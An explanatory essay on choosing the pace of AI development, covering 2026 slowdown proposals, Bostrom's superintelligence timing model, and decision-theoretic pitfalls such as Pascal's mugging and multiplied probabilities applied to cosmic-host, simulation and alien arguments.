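# Deciding how fast to develop AI when an argument rests on premises nobody can check

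## The choice of pace and the premises that cannot be checked

The pace of AI development is how fast companies train and use AI systems more capable than existing ones. People have proposed slowing it since at least 2023. In 2026 the leading companies began asking for the means to slow it, largely out of concern about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Most arguments about pace concern questions that evidence can help answer, such as how often current models misbehave, how quickly safety research advances, and how many people die each year of diseases that better AI might cure.

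Some philosophers and AI researchers make a different kind of argument, based on claims about the universe at large. For example, our world may be a computation run by other beings, alien civilisations may compete with us for the same region of space, or our choices may be evidence of what distant agents choose. Any of these, if true, might change the best speed for building AI. Each is an *unverifiable premise*, a claim about the world that no available observation can settle before the decision is due.

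### What slowing down means, and who can do it

Slowing AI development can mean several different measures. A pause stops the training of new frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A deployment delay lets training continue but holds a finished model back from customers, or from the company's own staff. A cap limits growth, for instance by rationing the computing power a company may use for AI research. A waiting period bars a new model from helping to build its successor for a set number of days. This slows recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Going faster means declining or lifting such limits. Governments also change the pace unintentionally, through chip export rules or taxes on data centres.

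The year's best-known appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", did not call for any of these measures immediately. In this open letter of July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances. The blogger thezvi, who endorses the letter, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it is a request to prepare for a slowdown and leaves open whether one should ever happen.

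In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, without a halt to training. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed the first stage of training its next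 model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes detailed AI scenarios, estimated how much time such measures would gain in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He found that the 60-to-90-day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's 14 days, kept up throughout, would gain about two weeks. The six-week training delay would hold off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because research would continue in the meantime. These estimates come from a model with wide error bars, but the gap between six weeks and three days is a good reason to check how much any proposed delay would slow the development of dangerous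 capabilities.

Lifland's own group, the AI Futures Project, proposes a much longer delay. In its *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, companies make their AI research public, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote when they announced the plan that superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. Proposals from the same year therefore range from a two-week wait to a ten-year delay.

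They also call on different people to act. A company with a lead over its rivals can use that lead to do safety work without anyone's permission. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he estimates current leads at a few months. A government can bind every company on its territory. The US government was already affecting the timing of releases in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Broader US legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that to change once Democrats took control of Congress in January. An international agreement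 would have the widest reach but is the hardest to secure, and Bostrom adds that a tightly enforced one might become a permanent ban. People also disagree about who should choose the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning the race.

The claim that nobody can choose the pace of AI development is too strong. A common view, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put in its headline, holds that rivals cannot slow down even if all of them would like to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, doubts that AI development has this structure. In his numerical example, the risk of human extinction is 50%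 if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing makes sense if your rival races, but if your rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may well not be worth that. Each side then does best by matching the other, so a slow pace can hold once both have chosen it. Whether the real numbers look like this is uncertain, and Carlsmith admits that a player who doesn't believe in the risk will race regardless.

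### An argument on checkable grounds

Bostrom's paper is a useful example of an argument about pace whose premises can mostly be checked against evidence. It compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the danger of living without it, and its simplest model has two options: launch now or never.

Without superintelligence, Bostrom supposes, the average person alive today has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1 / 0.0007, or some 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everybody at once. Launching lengthens expected life if

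(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400. If superintelligence stretched the remaining 40 years only to 60, the same sum would put the limit at one third.

Bostrom next models the choice of launch date, since nobody faces a choice between launching now and never launching. The best date balances the fall in risk during a delay against the deaths that occur in the meantime. Under his formula, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, an immediate launch gives 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 expected years of life. Waiting two years cuts the risk to 40.5% and raises the expectation to about 794 years, after allowing for deaths during the wait. If the risk starts at 5% instead, the same delay lowers the expectation from 1,330 years to about 1,280. Whether the delay helps therefore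 depends on an estimate of the initial risk, which people dispute fiercely but could revise after testing real systems. In a later version of Bostrom's model, the launch date depends on the results of such tests, with failures lengthening the wait and passes shortening it.

The most damaging criticism is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In his formula, each of them loses about 40 years if humanity goes extinct, and the loss of future generations counts for nothing. Anyone who gives those generations even modest weight will get a much lower limit than 97%. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes this objection in *Full speed ahead!* and adds two more. The model measures well-being and leaves out most of what people want, including their wishes for those who come after them. It also leaves out consent, which Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of humanity should give before anyone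 takes such a gamble. Other readers found an awkward case in a footnote, where Bostrom lets *x* stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% their 1,400 years then passes the test, because 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, which is more than the 40 years lost.

Bostrom replies that the calculation shows what would lengthen life expectancy under its assumptions, not what risk is acceptable. He has said that he would not endorse the existing-people stance all things considered, and regards it as one of several perspectives in a sensible moral view. The paper itself disclaims support for any particular policy. Haggstrom anticipated this defence and calls it a deniability clause. He has a point about how people will quote the 97%, but Bostrom's defence is logically sound. The calculation correctly answers a narrow question, and a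 decision-maker with wider concerns has to answer a broader one.

### What Bostrom sets aside

The paper has a second limit, which its critics mention far less. Bostrom divides the considerations that might bear on the timing of superintelligence into two kinds. *Mundane* considerations are the ordinary, secular ones that educated modern people would not find outlandish once they accepted that the technology was possible. *Arcane* considerations are all the rest. He lists several, including simulation theory, aliens, trade between superintelligences, theology, the moral status of digital minds, infinite ethics, anthropics (reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer) and noncausal decision theories, which hold that a choice can matter for more than its effects.

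The paper covers only the mundane realm. Bostrom calls the arcane "relevant and important" but leaves it out because it is harder to analyze and would obscure simpler points. He discusses part of it in a 2024 paper on the "cosmic host", his name for whatever powerful beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. In a footnote, he remarks that if the arcane is included, a person's expected remaining lifespan may be infinite both with superintelligence and without it. The comparison of 40 years with 1,400 would then no longer apply.

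This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that a reader who accepts the whole paper and agrees with its author that arcane considerations matter still does not know whether to develop AI faster or slower.

### Three ways of being uncheckable

Whether a claim is arcane does not determine whether it can be tested, and even an ordinary claim can be impossible to test in time. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is one example, because nobody can measure death rates under superintelligent medicine without first building the superintelligence. Someone who has to decide needs to know why the evidence is missing, and there are three possible reasons.

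A premise may be unverified only because the evidence has not been gathered yet. For example, nobody knows today whether a certain safety technique works on the next generation of models, but an experiment of a few months could show whether it does. It is often sensible to run the experiment and base the decision on the result. Such a claim counts as an unverifiable premise only if the decision cannot wait for the experiment.

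Other evidence could be obtained in principle, but not by the deadline. One example is evidence for the claim that an alien civilisation is expanding towards galaxies our descendants might settle. An observer in the right place could see that civilisation, and our descendants may meet it in the far future, but a panel that must rule on AI this year cannot check the claim. Postponing the ruling would help only if the panel could wait until the evidence arrived, and waiting is itself one of the options under dispute.

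Some claims cannot be settled by any observation. One example is the claim that our world is a simulation that looks exactly as an unsimulated world would. Any observation would be equally likely in either world, so it could not favour one answer over the other. A flawed simulation might contain errors we could detect, but for a perfect one, more time and better instruments would not help. We could only use general reasoning about how likely such a world is to begin with.

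### Weighing outcomes by their probability

The standard way to decide without knowing the facts uses three ideas, which a simple example can illustrate. The hosts of a garden party can rent a tent for $300. If it rains and they have no tent, they lose $2,000 worth of food and equipment. They think the chance of rain is 20%. That figure is their *credence*, the probability they assign to a claim based on how confident they are in it. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Going without the tent has an expected value of 0.2 × −$2,000, or −$400. Renting it costs $300 whether or not it rains, so the hosts should rent. The two options have the same expected value at a credence of 15%, called the *break-even credence*, and below it the hosts should not rent.

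Dollars or years of life may be a poor measure of how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. Bostrom gives an example of this too. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them at once on tails. Someone with 40 years left would have an even chance of 80 years or none, which averages to the 40 they already have. Most people would refuse even if heads gave them one more year, which would raise the average to 40.5. Decision theorists describe such preferences with *utility*, the number a decision theory gives an outcome before weighting it by probability. Utility need not rise in proportion to dollars or years. If immediate death has a utility of 0, 40 more years a utility of 1, and 80 more years a utility of 1.5, the coin flip has an expected utility of only 0.75, so refusing it is rational.

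### The panel

An invented panel now takes the place of the hosts, and it has the power to impose a two-year delay on frontier AI development. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. The panel first considers everything it can check, including safety progress, deaths from disease, and the behaviour of rival countries. It concludes that delay is better by 1 unit, where a unit is some fixed amount of whatever the panel cares about.

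A witness then presents an argument from an unverifiable premise. If the premise is true, a two-year delay forfeits something enormous, worth 10⁹ (a billion) units. The witness does not ask the panel to believe this, only to grant it a probability of 10⁻⁶, one in a million. That seems modest, and the panel has no observation with which to refuse. If utility rises in step with value, the sum is

1 − (10⁻⁶ × 10⁹) = 1 − 1,000 = −999.

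The expected loss from the unverifiable premise outweighs everything the panel could check by 1,000 to 1. If the panel goes by expected value alone, it must reject the delay, even though the premise is almost certainly false and delay is almost certainly the better choice.

The arithmetic is correct. Philosophers call a case like this Pascal's mugging, and fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than a chance of some sufficiently great good, however tiny the chance. The panel should worry about how little its own expertise now affects the verdict. Its break-even credence is one in a billion, so to keep the delay it would have to think the premise a thousand times less likely than it has said, on a question where it has no data. Better evidence about AI would hardly help. If new safety research showed the delay to be worth 10 units, or 100, the verdict would be the same. It would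 change only if the checkable case for delay grew more than a thousandfold.

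## Writing the argument out as a chain of claims

The witness has given the panel a premise and a loss, but not the steps between them. The panel should ask for those steps in writing, as a numbered list of claims that ends in a conclusion about how fast to develop AI. The panel then notes beside each claim whether any evidence could bear on it before the decision, and assigns it a *conditional probability*, the probability that the claim is true if all the earlier ones are. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability that every claim is true.

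Many ideas about simulators or aliens don't lead to a conclusion about AI timing, but an argument in Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) does. The paper is a sixteen-page draft in outline form, and Bostrom hedges most of its claims with "may" or "might".

### From a cosmic host to a short timeline

Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because it could exist in several ways. Our world may be a simulation, in which case it has a simulator. The universe may be infinite, or so large that advanced civilisations have almost certainly arisen somewhere in it. There may be other universes, or a god. Humanity may also build a superintelligence that later becomes part of the host.

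The host could care what happens in our region even if it doesn't control it, whether because aliens are too far away or because simulators have reasons not to interfere. It could still influence us by rewarding or punishing, in places it does control, the behaviour it predicts from us. Bostrom suggests that the host's members may share *cosmic norms*, either because the values of advanced societies converge or because the members find it worthwhile to coordinate. We would have a prudential reason to respect such norms, since we might one day come within the host's reach, and perhaps a moral reason too. Bostrom compares us to a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment who may be strong enough to shut the window but has reason not to, because all the other passengers want it open.

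The host might want superintelligence here because humans know little about cosmic norms and can do almost nothing beyond one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms better than we can and act on them across a much larger region. The host would welcome this only if it expected the region to be better as a result, and a quarrelsome superintelligence might be worse than none.

Timing could matter to the host in three ways. One is the mere passage of time. Bostrom judges this fairly unimportant, since a century is negligible on an astronomical scale, but he adds some complications. Around 60 million people die each year, and a benevolent host might mind. If the number of digital minds doubles about once a year, a one-year pause just before superintelligence could more than double the amount of digital life lived before it arrives. For a simulator, delay may reduce the computing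 required if the simulation stops on a fixed date, but may increase it if the simulation runs until superintelligence appears.

Bostrom gives more weight to the chance that humanity never builds superintelligence at all. Natural disasters are unlikely to end civilisation in the next few centuries, but new weapons could do so much sooner, and AI-powered censorship and lie detection could lock society into permanent stagnation. He argues that most delays leave more time for one of these to happen. He allows for exceptions, because a race could itself start a war that destroys civilisation.

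The kind of delay matters too. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer about a year ahead of its closest competitor discovers how to build superintelligence and voluntarily waits six months to double-check its safety mechanisms. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a global moratorium on running advanced AI models shortly before superintelligence becomes possible. Competition limits how long the developer can wait, but the moratorium could outlast its six months, because opinion may harden and the enforcement agencies may gain power and an interest in keeping it. Bostrom therefore expects the moratorium to raise the chance that superintelligence never arrives more than the developer's pause would.

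Finally, timing could change the character of the superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers longer to solve alignment, but starting earlier might be safer if it leaves less spare computing power for a sudden leap in capability. Whether the host would prefer an AI aligned with humans is also unclear. Human wants are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. If misaligned AIs tend to want everything and compete with one another, the host may hope that we solve alignment. But if misaligned AIs all end up with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of them, it may welcome another. Bostrom cannot say whether a shorter timeline helps or hurts here.

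He therefore concludes only that, other things being equal, the host seems to disfavour delays that significantly raise the chance that humanity never builds superintelligence. If a delay does not raise that chance, the host may prefer that people take the time to solve alignment.

### The chain with numbers

Here is the argument as the panel might write it down, applied to its own two-year delay. The probabilities are invented.

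| Claim | Could evidence bear on it in time? | Probability, given the claims above |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A cosmic host exists. | Barely. Astronomy can suggest how large the universe is, but not who lives in it. | 0.5 |
| 2. The host has norms that apply to what we do. | No. | 0.5 |
| 3. We have reason to follow those norms. | No. This is a matter for philosophical argument. | 0.5 |
| 4. The norms favour building superintelligence here. | No. | 0.5 |
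| 5. The delay makes it significantly more likely that humanity never builds it. | Partly. Past moratoria offer some evidence. | 0.5 |
| 6. No benefit of the delay, such as a better-behaved superintelligence, outweighs this for the host. | Partly. Researchers can study what delay does for safety, but not what the host prefers. | 0.5 |
| **Verdict: the host's norms count against the delay.** | | **0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016** |

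Each claim has a 50% chance of being true, but the chance that all six are true is about 1.6%, or one in 64. A reader who accepts each "may" in turn can easily miss this. But 1.6% is still more than 15,000 times the one in a million that the witness asked for. It would take twenty claims at 0.5 each to get the probability that low. If the panel kept the witness's stakes of 10⁹ units, its expected loss would rise from 1,000 units to more than 15 million. Writing an argument out can therefore make the problem of tiny probabilities worse.

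The table also separates the claims about the host from the political claim about whether a two-year delay would become permanent. The political claim is about institutions, so the panel can investigate it without any opinion on aliens or gods.

### Doubts about the host

The claims about the host rest on further assumptions, which Bostrom's outline only partly states. One critic has put them in order, with each depending on the ones before it. The beings must be rational in some sense we would recognise. At least some of them must be able to coordinate on a large scale. They must have stable preferences about the cosmos, some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover what they are.

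Even the first claims in the chain are open to doubt. Human reasoning may be an accident of evolution that few other species share. Octopuses cope well with their surroundings without advanced technology, and an alien species could be well adapted to its world and still have no concept of a norm. Coordination is also difficult, because messages between distant civilisations may take millennia. The members of the host would have to predict one another's choices instead, which works badly between minds that have little in common.

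Advanced civilisations may also have no wish to influence anyone. They might be indifferent, or hide for fear of attack. Under the aestivation hypothesis, they are lying dormant until the universe cools and computing becomes more efficient. Bostrom's definition of the host partly answers this objection, because it includes only beings whose preferences dominate. If most civilisations are dormant or hiding, the few that care about distant regions may dominate. But then the host could be a few strong powers imposing their will, and a rule that holds only because someone can enforce it is closer to domination than to a norm. We might be wise to obey such a rule without having any moral duty to.

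The highest rung matters most for timing. Bostrom expects the host to want superintelligence partly because a superintelligence would be better at working out the norms. But even a superintelligence may not be able to tell by reasoning alone whether a host exists. It might need observations, such as a signal from another civilisation, and those may never come.

The same critic then ran *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a set of experiments in which AI language models discussed Bostrom's paper at length. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and ECL is a proposal for cooperating with distant agents who reason as we do.) One good objection from these conversations was that deferring to simulators requires an entirely different normative framework from deferring to aliens. A simulator might be able to switch our world off, while a distant civilisation might never be able to reach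 it. The word "host" covers both, so a chain can begin with evidence for one kind of being and end with the preferences of another. The panel can avoid this by writing a separate chain for each kind of host and adding up the results without counting any overlap twice.

### How the multiplication goes wrong

In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver did the same calculation as in the table. He listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. His win did not by itself show that the forecast was wrong, but Silver concluded that he had made a mistake. In a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 10 or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* faults the method because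 the choice of six hurdles was arbitrary and because Silver treated them as independent, although success at one stage of a campaign changes the odds at the next.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People estimate the probability of each stage on its own and multiply the results, when they should estimate each one assuming that all the earlier stages have succeeded. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rule adjust too little. If Trump has already cleared four hurdles, the forecaster's original picture of him was probably wrong, and the forecaster should give him much better odds on the last two. Silver's method implied a 25% chance at that point, while prediction markets gave 74%. People also prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push the overall probability of almost anything towards zero by listing more stages.

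The same error can occur in the host chain. Suppose the panel considered claims 2, 3 and 4 separately and gave each a probability of 0.5. If a host exists and its members have agreed on norms, they are probably cooperative, which makes the next claims more plausible. Raising those three probabilities to 0.8 raises the probability of the whole chain from 1.6% to 6.4%.

Dependence between the claims can also lower the total. If the host is a simulator, it may be able to decide whether superintelligence develops in our world. A human moratorium would then be less likely to prevent superintelligence permanently, so claim 5 should get a lower number.

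Still, multiplying probabilities is not a fallacy in itself. Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought them much less likely. Another reader recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time. Kaufman's reply and the forecasters' practice are more convincing than Yudkowsky's objection. The danger is that people will put in bad numbers, but a written chain at least lets others see and challenge them.

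A different mistake is to treat the product as the probability of the conclusion. Philosophers of religion have argued about this at length. Alvin Plantinga objected to a historical case for Christianity by splitting it into six claims, giving each a probability of around 0.8 or 0.9, and multiplying them to get 0.35. Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga’s Argument from “Dwindling Probabilities”*, answers that this figure is only a lower bound, because the conclusion could be true even if some of the steps are false. The full probability is

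P(verdict) = P(chain holds) + P(chain fails) × P(verdict, given that the chain fails).

If the host chain has a 1.6% chance of holding, and the verdict has a 10% chance of being right for some other reason, the verdict has about an 11% chance of being right overall. The other reasons must not include any that the panel has already counted elsewhere. For example, a moratorium that never ended would also deprive living people of better medicine, but the panel has already counted that among its checkable considerations.

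Swinburne adds that a long chain of claims need not lose much probability if the claims fit together well. If 90 widgets drawn at random from a batch of 100 are all red, the chance that the other ten are red too may be as high as 0.9, which means that each of those ten claims has a probability of about 0.99. According to Biola University's *Problem of Dwindling Probabilities*, Plantinga later accepted that a longer set of claims can also become more probable than a shorter one if new evidence comes in with each addition. New evidence can do little for the host argument, because hardly any is available for its first four claims. Those claims would have to support one another as closely as the widget claims do, and the doubts about alien minds suggest that they don't.

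Listing alternatives can just as easily inflate a probability, an error discussed in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Suppose someone names ten ways for a cosmic host to exist and gives each a 10% chance. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and a longer list would raise it further. Bostrom's list of possible hosts could lead readers into this mistake, though he does not assign probabilities to them.

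### Speed, delay or a certain kind of delay

After writing out the chain, the panel should check what its last line supports. The premise may favour speed, favour delay, or only count against certain kinds of delay. Readers of Bostrom's paper have disagreed about which. Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024) presents him as increasingly open to building superintelligence fast. Cannon's *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), a sympathetic religious reading, notes that the host may care less about speed than about the probability that superintelligence arrives. Cannon is closer to the text. Bostrom says the host might favour a short timeline, but his main reason is that long delays may become permanent.

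On that reading, the argument hardly applies to a company that uses its lead for safety work, but it applies more strongly to a global regime with its own inspectors and no end date. Amodei's proposed waiting period falls somewhere in between, since it would start short but could be extended.

The panel's two-year delay is mandatory, so the panel might try to make it end automatically. Suppose the witness's loss of 10⁹ units is based on the delay raising the chance of never building superintelligence by one percentage point. If the panel adds a fixed end date and a ban on renewal, and these cut that rise to a hundredth of a point, the expected loss at the witness's original probability of one in a million falls from 1,000 units to 10. That is still ten times the 1 unit by which delay was better on checkable grounds. To break even, the panel would have to cut the rise to a thousandth of a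 percentage point, and nobody can predict the politics of a moratorium that precisely.

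## What simulators or aliens would imply about speed

The panel's separate chains for simulators and for aliens each lead to several arguments about pace, and these don't all point the same way.

### The simulation argument

The best-known case for simulators is a paper that Bostrom published in 2003. It concerns *ancestor simulations*, computer models of a civilisation's past so detailed that the people in them are conscious. The philosopher Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, sets out Bostrom's conclusion as three options, of which at least one must be true:

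1. Almost all civilisations go extinct before they can run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost all civilisations that could run them have no interest in doing so.
3. We are probably living in an ancestor simulation.

If the first two are false, some civilisations do run ancestor simulations, and they could run an enormous number. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* illustrates the scale with Bostrom's figures. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has enough resources to simulate 10²⁹ human lives per second. If no more than 10¹² people live before humanity spreads into space, using 10⁻¹⁷ of those resources for one second would produce as many simulated people as real ones.

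Bostrom turns a count of people into a credence using what he calls a "bland indifference principle". People who cannot tell whether they are simulated should divide their credence evenly among all the people they might be. If there are 999 simulated people for every unsimulated one, each should be 99.9% confident of being simulated. Bostrom's overall credence in the simulation hypothesis is much lower, about one third, because he doesn't know which of the three options is true and suggests splitting one's confidence roughly evenly between them.

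Greene answers an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the argument requires us to be as sure of its assumptions about future computing as we are of having hands. Greene replies that simulated people do have hands, which are made of computation. This defends our belief that we have hands, but it doesn't show that we know anything about the simulators. If we are simulated, everything we have learned about computers comes from inside the simulation, and the machines outside may be different.

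A stronger objection is that the indifference principle applies only to people who cannot tell which of them they are. Suppose a building contains nine simulated people, all with tentacles, and one unsimulated person with arms. If you know this and see that you have arms, you know you are the unsimulated one. Our descendants' simulations would get many details of our time wrong, so perhaps nobody in them would see exactly the books on your shelf. In that case, you could use those books to tell that you are not simulated.

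Defenders can reply that the books prove little. If a civilisation with your bookshelf in its past might run simulations, so might one with a slightly different past, and one of its simulations might contain your bookshelf. Nothing you can see rules that out. This version of the argument is better, but it rests on how plausible such worlds seemed before anyone looked at the evidence, and no longer on a count. Bostrom's one third is therefore a judgement that others may reasonably reject.

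### Simulators who might switch us off

Simulators matter to the pace of AI if what we build affects whether they keep our world running. Greene thinks starting our own ancestor simulations might, because any computing done inside a simulation ultimately runs on the simulators' machines. If the people in our simulations start their own, and so on, the demand on those machines has no limit. Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) quotes a calculation in which every world runs a million simulations. Sixteen levels of nesting would then produce 10⁹⁶ simulations, which is 10,000 times the number of bits of information available for computing in the whole universe.

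Programmers usually terminate a runaway program. Simulators could instead change our physics or desires so that we never built advanced AI, but that would spoil the experiment if they were studying human history.

Greene examines the resulting choice through an invented computer scientist called Margaret. She has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program kills any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is real and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it is worth 0. Since her copies reason as she does, a decision to run the program is evidence that the original Margaret ran it too, and therefore that she herself is a copy. If running it would make her 90% confident of being simulated, its expected value is

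(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × −1) = −0.8,

so she should leave it alone. This is the verdict of evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about, and some of its defenders find no stable answer here. The more certain Margaret is that she will run the program, the more dangerous it looks, and the more certain she is that she won't, the safer it looks.

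We know much less about our simulators than Margaret knows about hers. Greene argues that this hardly matters, because running an experiment is irrational unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, only extreme rewards could have justified continuing the research. Some physicists have proposed looking for signs of a simulation in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene warns that such a test might lead the simulators to end our world, which means a premise may go unchecked because checking it is dangerous.

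Greene's paper is about simulations and does not discuss how fast to develop AI. A superintelligence could probably build ancestor simulations soon after it arrived, so a delay would postpone the danger they pose. But Greene distinguishes ancestor simulations from other heavy computing, since even a giant computer simulating billions of blissful minds needs a limited and predictable amount of power. The obvious remedy is therefore to ban ancestor simulations, which a well-behaved superintelligence might enforce better than we could.

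A ban would not help if simulators dislike the whole era that superintelligence begins. Greene quotes Bostrom's suggestion that simulating even one advanced civilisation may take too much computing power, in which case we should expect the simulation to end just before we become one. A two-year delay would then give about 8 billion people two more years each, or 16 billion years of life. That benefit is large but far smaller than saving the future, which would still be lost unless humanity never went ahead.

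Simulators might also be interested in the arrival of superintelligence. Miller and Turchin argued in 2025 that we live in a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI that pursues one worthless goal with superhuman skill. In their account, it expects to meet other superintelligences as it spreads through the universe, so it studies how biological species create them. Their follow-up, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, asks it to keep the simulation running because we might be useful to it. Their main evidence is that we are alive just as our species is about to build superintelligence. But people would be alive at that moment in an unsimulated history too, so the coincidence supports their view only if simulators simulate this period far more often than other periods.

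If Miller and Turchin are right, the simulator may end the experiment once our superintelligence appears and provides its answer, which favours delay. But the simulator might also abandon a run that has stalled, and a long moratorium could make our world look stalled. The letter also points out that keeping us running would take very few extra resources, which weakens both the argument for delay and the argument against it.

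### When most lives like ours are short

Tomasik's own argument does not depend on anything the simulators want. Suppose that for every real Earth there are many simulated ones that last only decades or centuries. If you help somebody now, your copies on the simulated Earths do the same, and all those people benefit. If you try to improve the far future, only the effort on the real Earth matters, because the others have no far future. Tomasik compares the expected impact of far-future efforts, L, with that of near-term efforts, S:

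L/S = (T × D) / (E/N + F).

| Symbol | Meaning | Tomasik's value |
|---|---|---|
| T | How much more it matters to influence a year of future digital experience than a year of life today | 10⁴, as if 0.01% of future experience were 10⁸ times as intense as ours |
| D | Discount for the difficulty of helping the far future | 10⁻³, of which 0.1 is for not knowing what helps and 0.01 for later generations undoing it |
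| E/N | Conscious experience on Earth in the next century or two, divided by all that an advanced civilisation will create | Perhaps below 10⁻³⁰ |
| F | Share of advanced civilisations' conscious computing that simulates planets about to settle space | 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁴ for ancestor simulations of any kind and 1% of those for this period |

With these values, far-future efforts are about 10⁷ times as important as near-term ones. If nobody ever ran such simulations, F would be zero and the ratio would be at least 10³¹, so simulations reduce the ratio by a factor of at least 10²⁴. Tomasik stresses that the inputs are guesses and that other plausible values would make near-term efforts more important.

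The argument does not require much confidence in the simulation hypothesis. Even if there is only a 1% chance that F is anywhere near 10⁻⁶, the ratio rises only to roughly 10⁹, still far below 10³¹, because that 1% of cases contains so many copies of us that they dominate the average.

Suppose the panel's 1 unit of benefit from delay is all near-term, the witness's loss of 10⁹ units is entirely in the far future, and there are 999 simulated panels for every real one, all making the same decision. The benefit of delay then occurs 1,000 times, for a total of 1,000 units. Only the real panel has a far future to lose, so the expected loss is still 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹, or 1,000 units. The benefit and the expected loss are equal, so with any more copies the panel should keep the delay.

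The panel would then be replacing one unverifiable premise with another. It would also have to accept that identical lives count separately. Some people think that a thousand copies of the same experience matter little more than one. If they are right, the benefit shrinks back towards 1 unit. Tomasik disagrees, and adds that different simulations would probably vary in their details anyway.

The argument favours whatever is better in the near term, which isn't always delay. The near-term effects of speed include earlier access to new medicine, but also the risk of an AI disaster that kills everyone alive. The argument also weakens the part of the usual case for caution that concerns the future generations extinction would prevent.

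### The dark forest

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) argues that we should develop AI faster as a precaution against aliens. Any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be a superintelligence, and we may need one of our own to detect it and defend ourselves. One reason to expect hostility is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, that every civilisation hides because any other might destroy it.

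Naudé presents this as two games. In the first, Earth decides whether to broadcast its existence. If it stays silent, both sides get a payoff of 0. If it broadcasts, nearby aliens can reply, ignore it or strike. Both sides still get 0 if the aliens reply or ignore the broadcast, but a strike destroys Earth and rids the aliens of a possible enemy. Earth should therefore stay silent, since broadcasting gains it nothing and could destroy it.

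In the second game, the aliens already know about Earth. If they strike, they gain and Earth is lost. If they wait, Earth can strike them, in which case Earth gains and they are lost. The aliens should therefore expect an attack and strike first.

These results depend on the payoffs, which make peaceful contact worth nothing and a strike free. Let *p* be the chance that Earth would one day destroy the aliens if they held back, *D* the size of their loss if it did, *b* the benefit of peaceful contact, and *c* the cost of striking. Striking is better for the aliens only if

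*p* × *D* > *b* + *c*.

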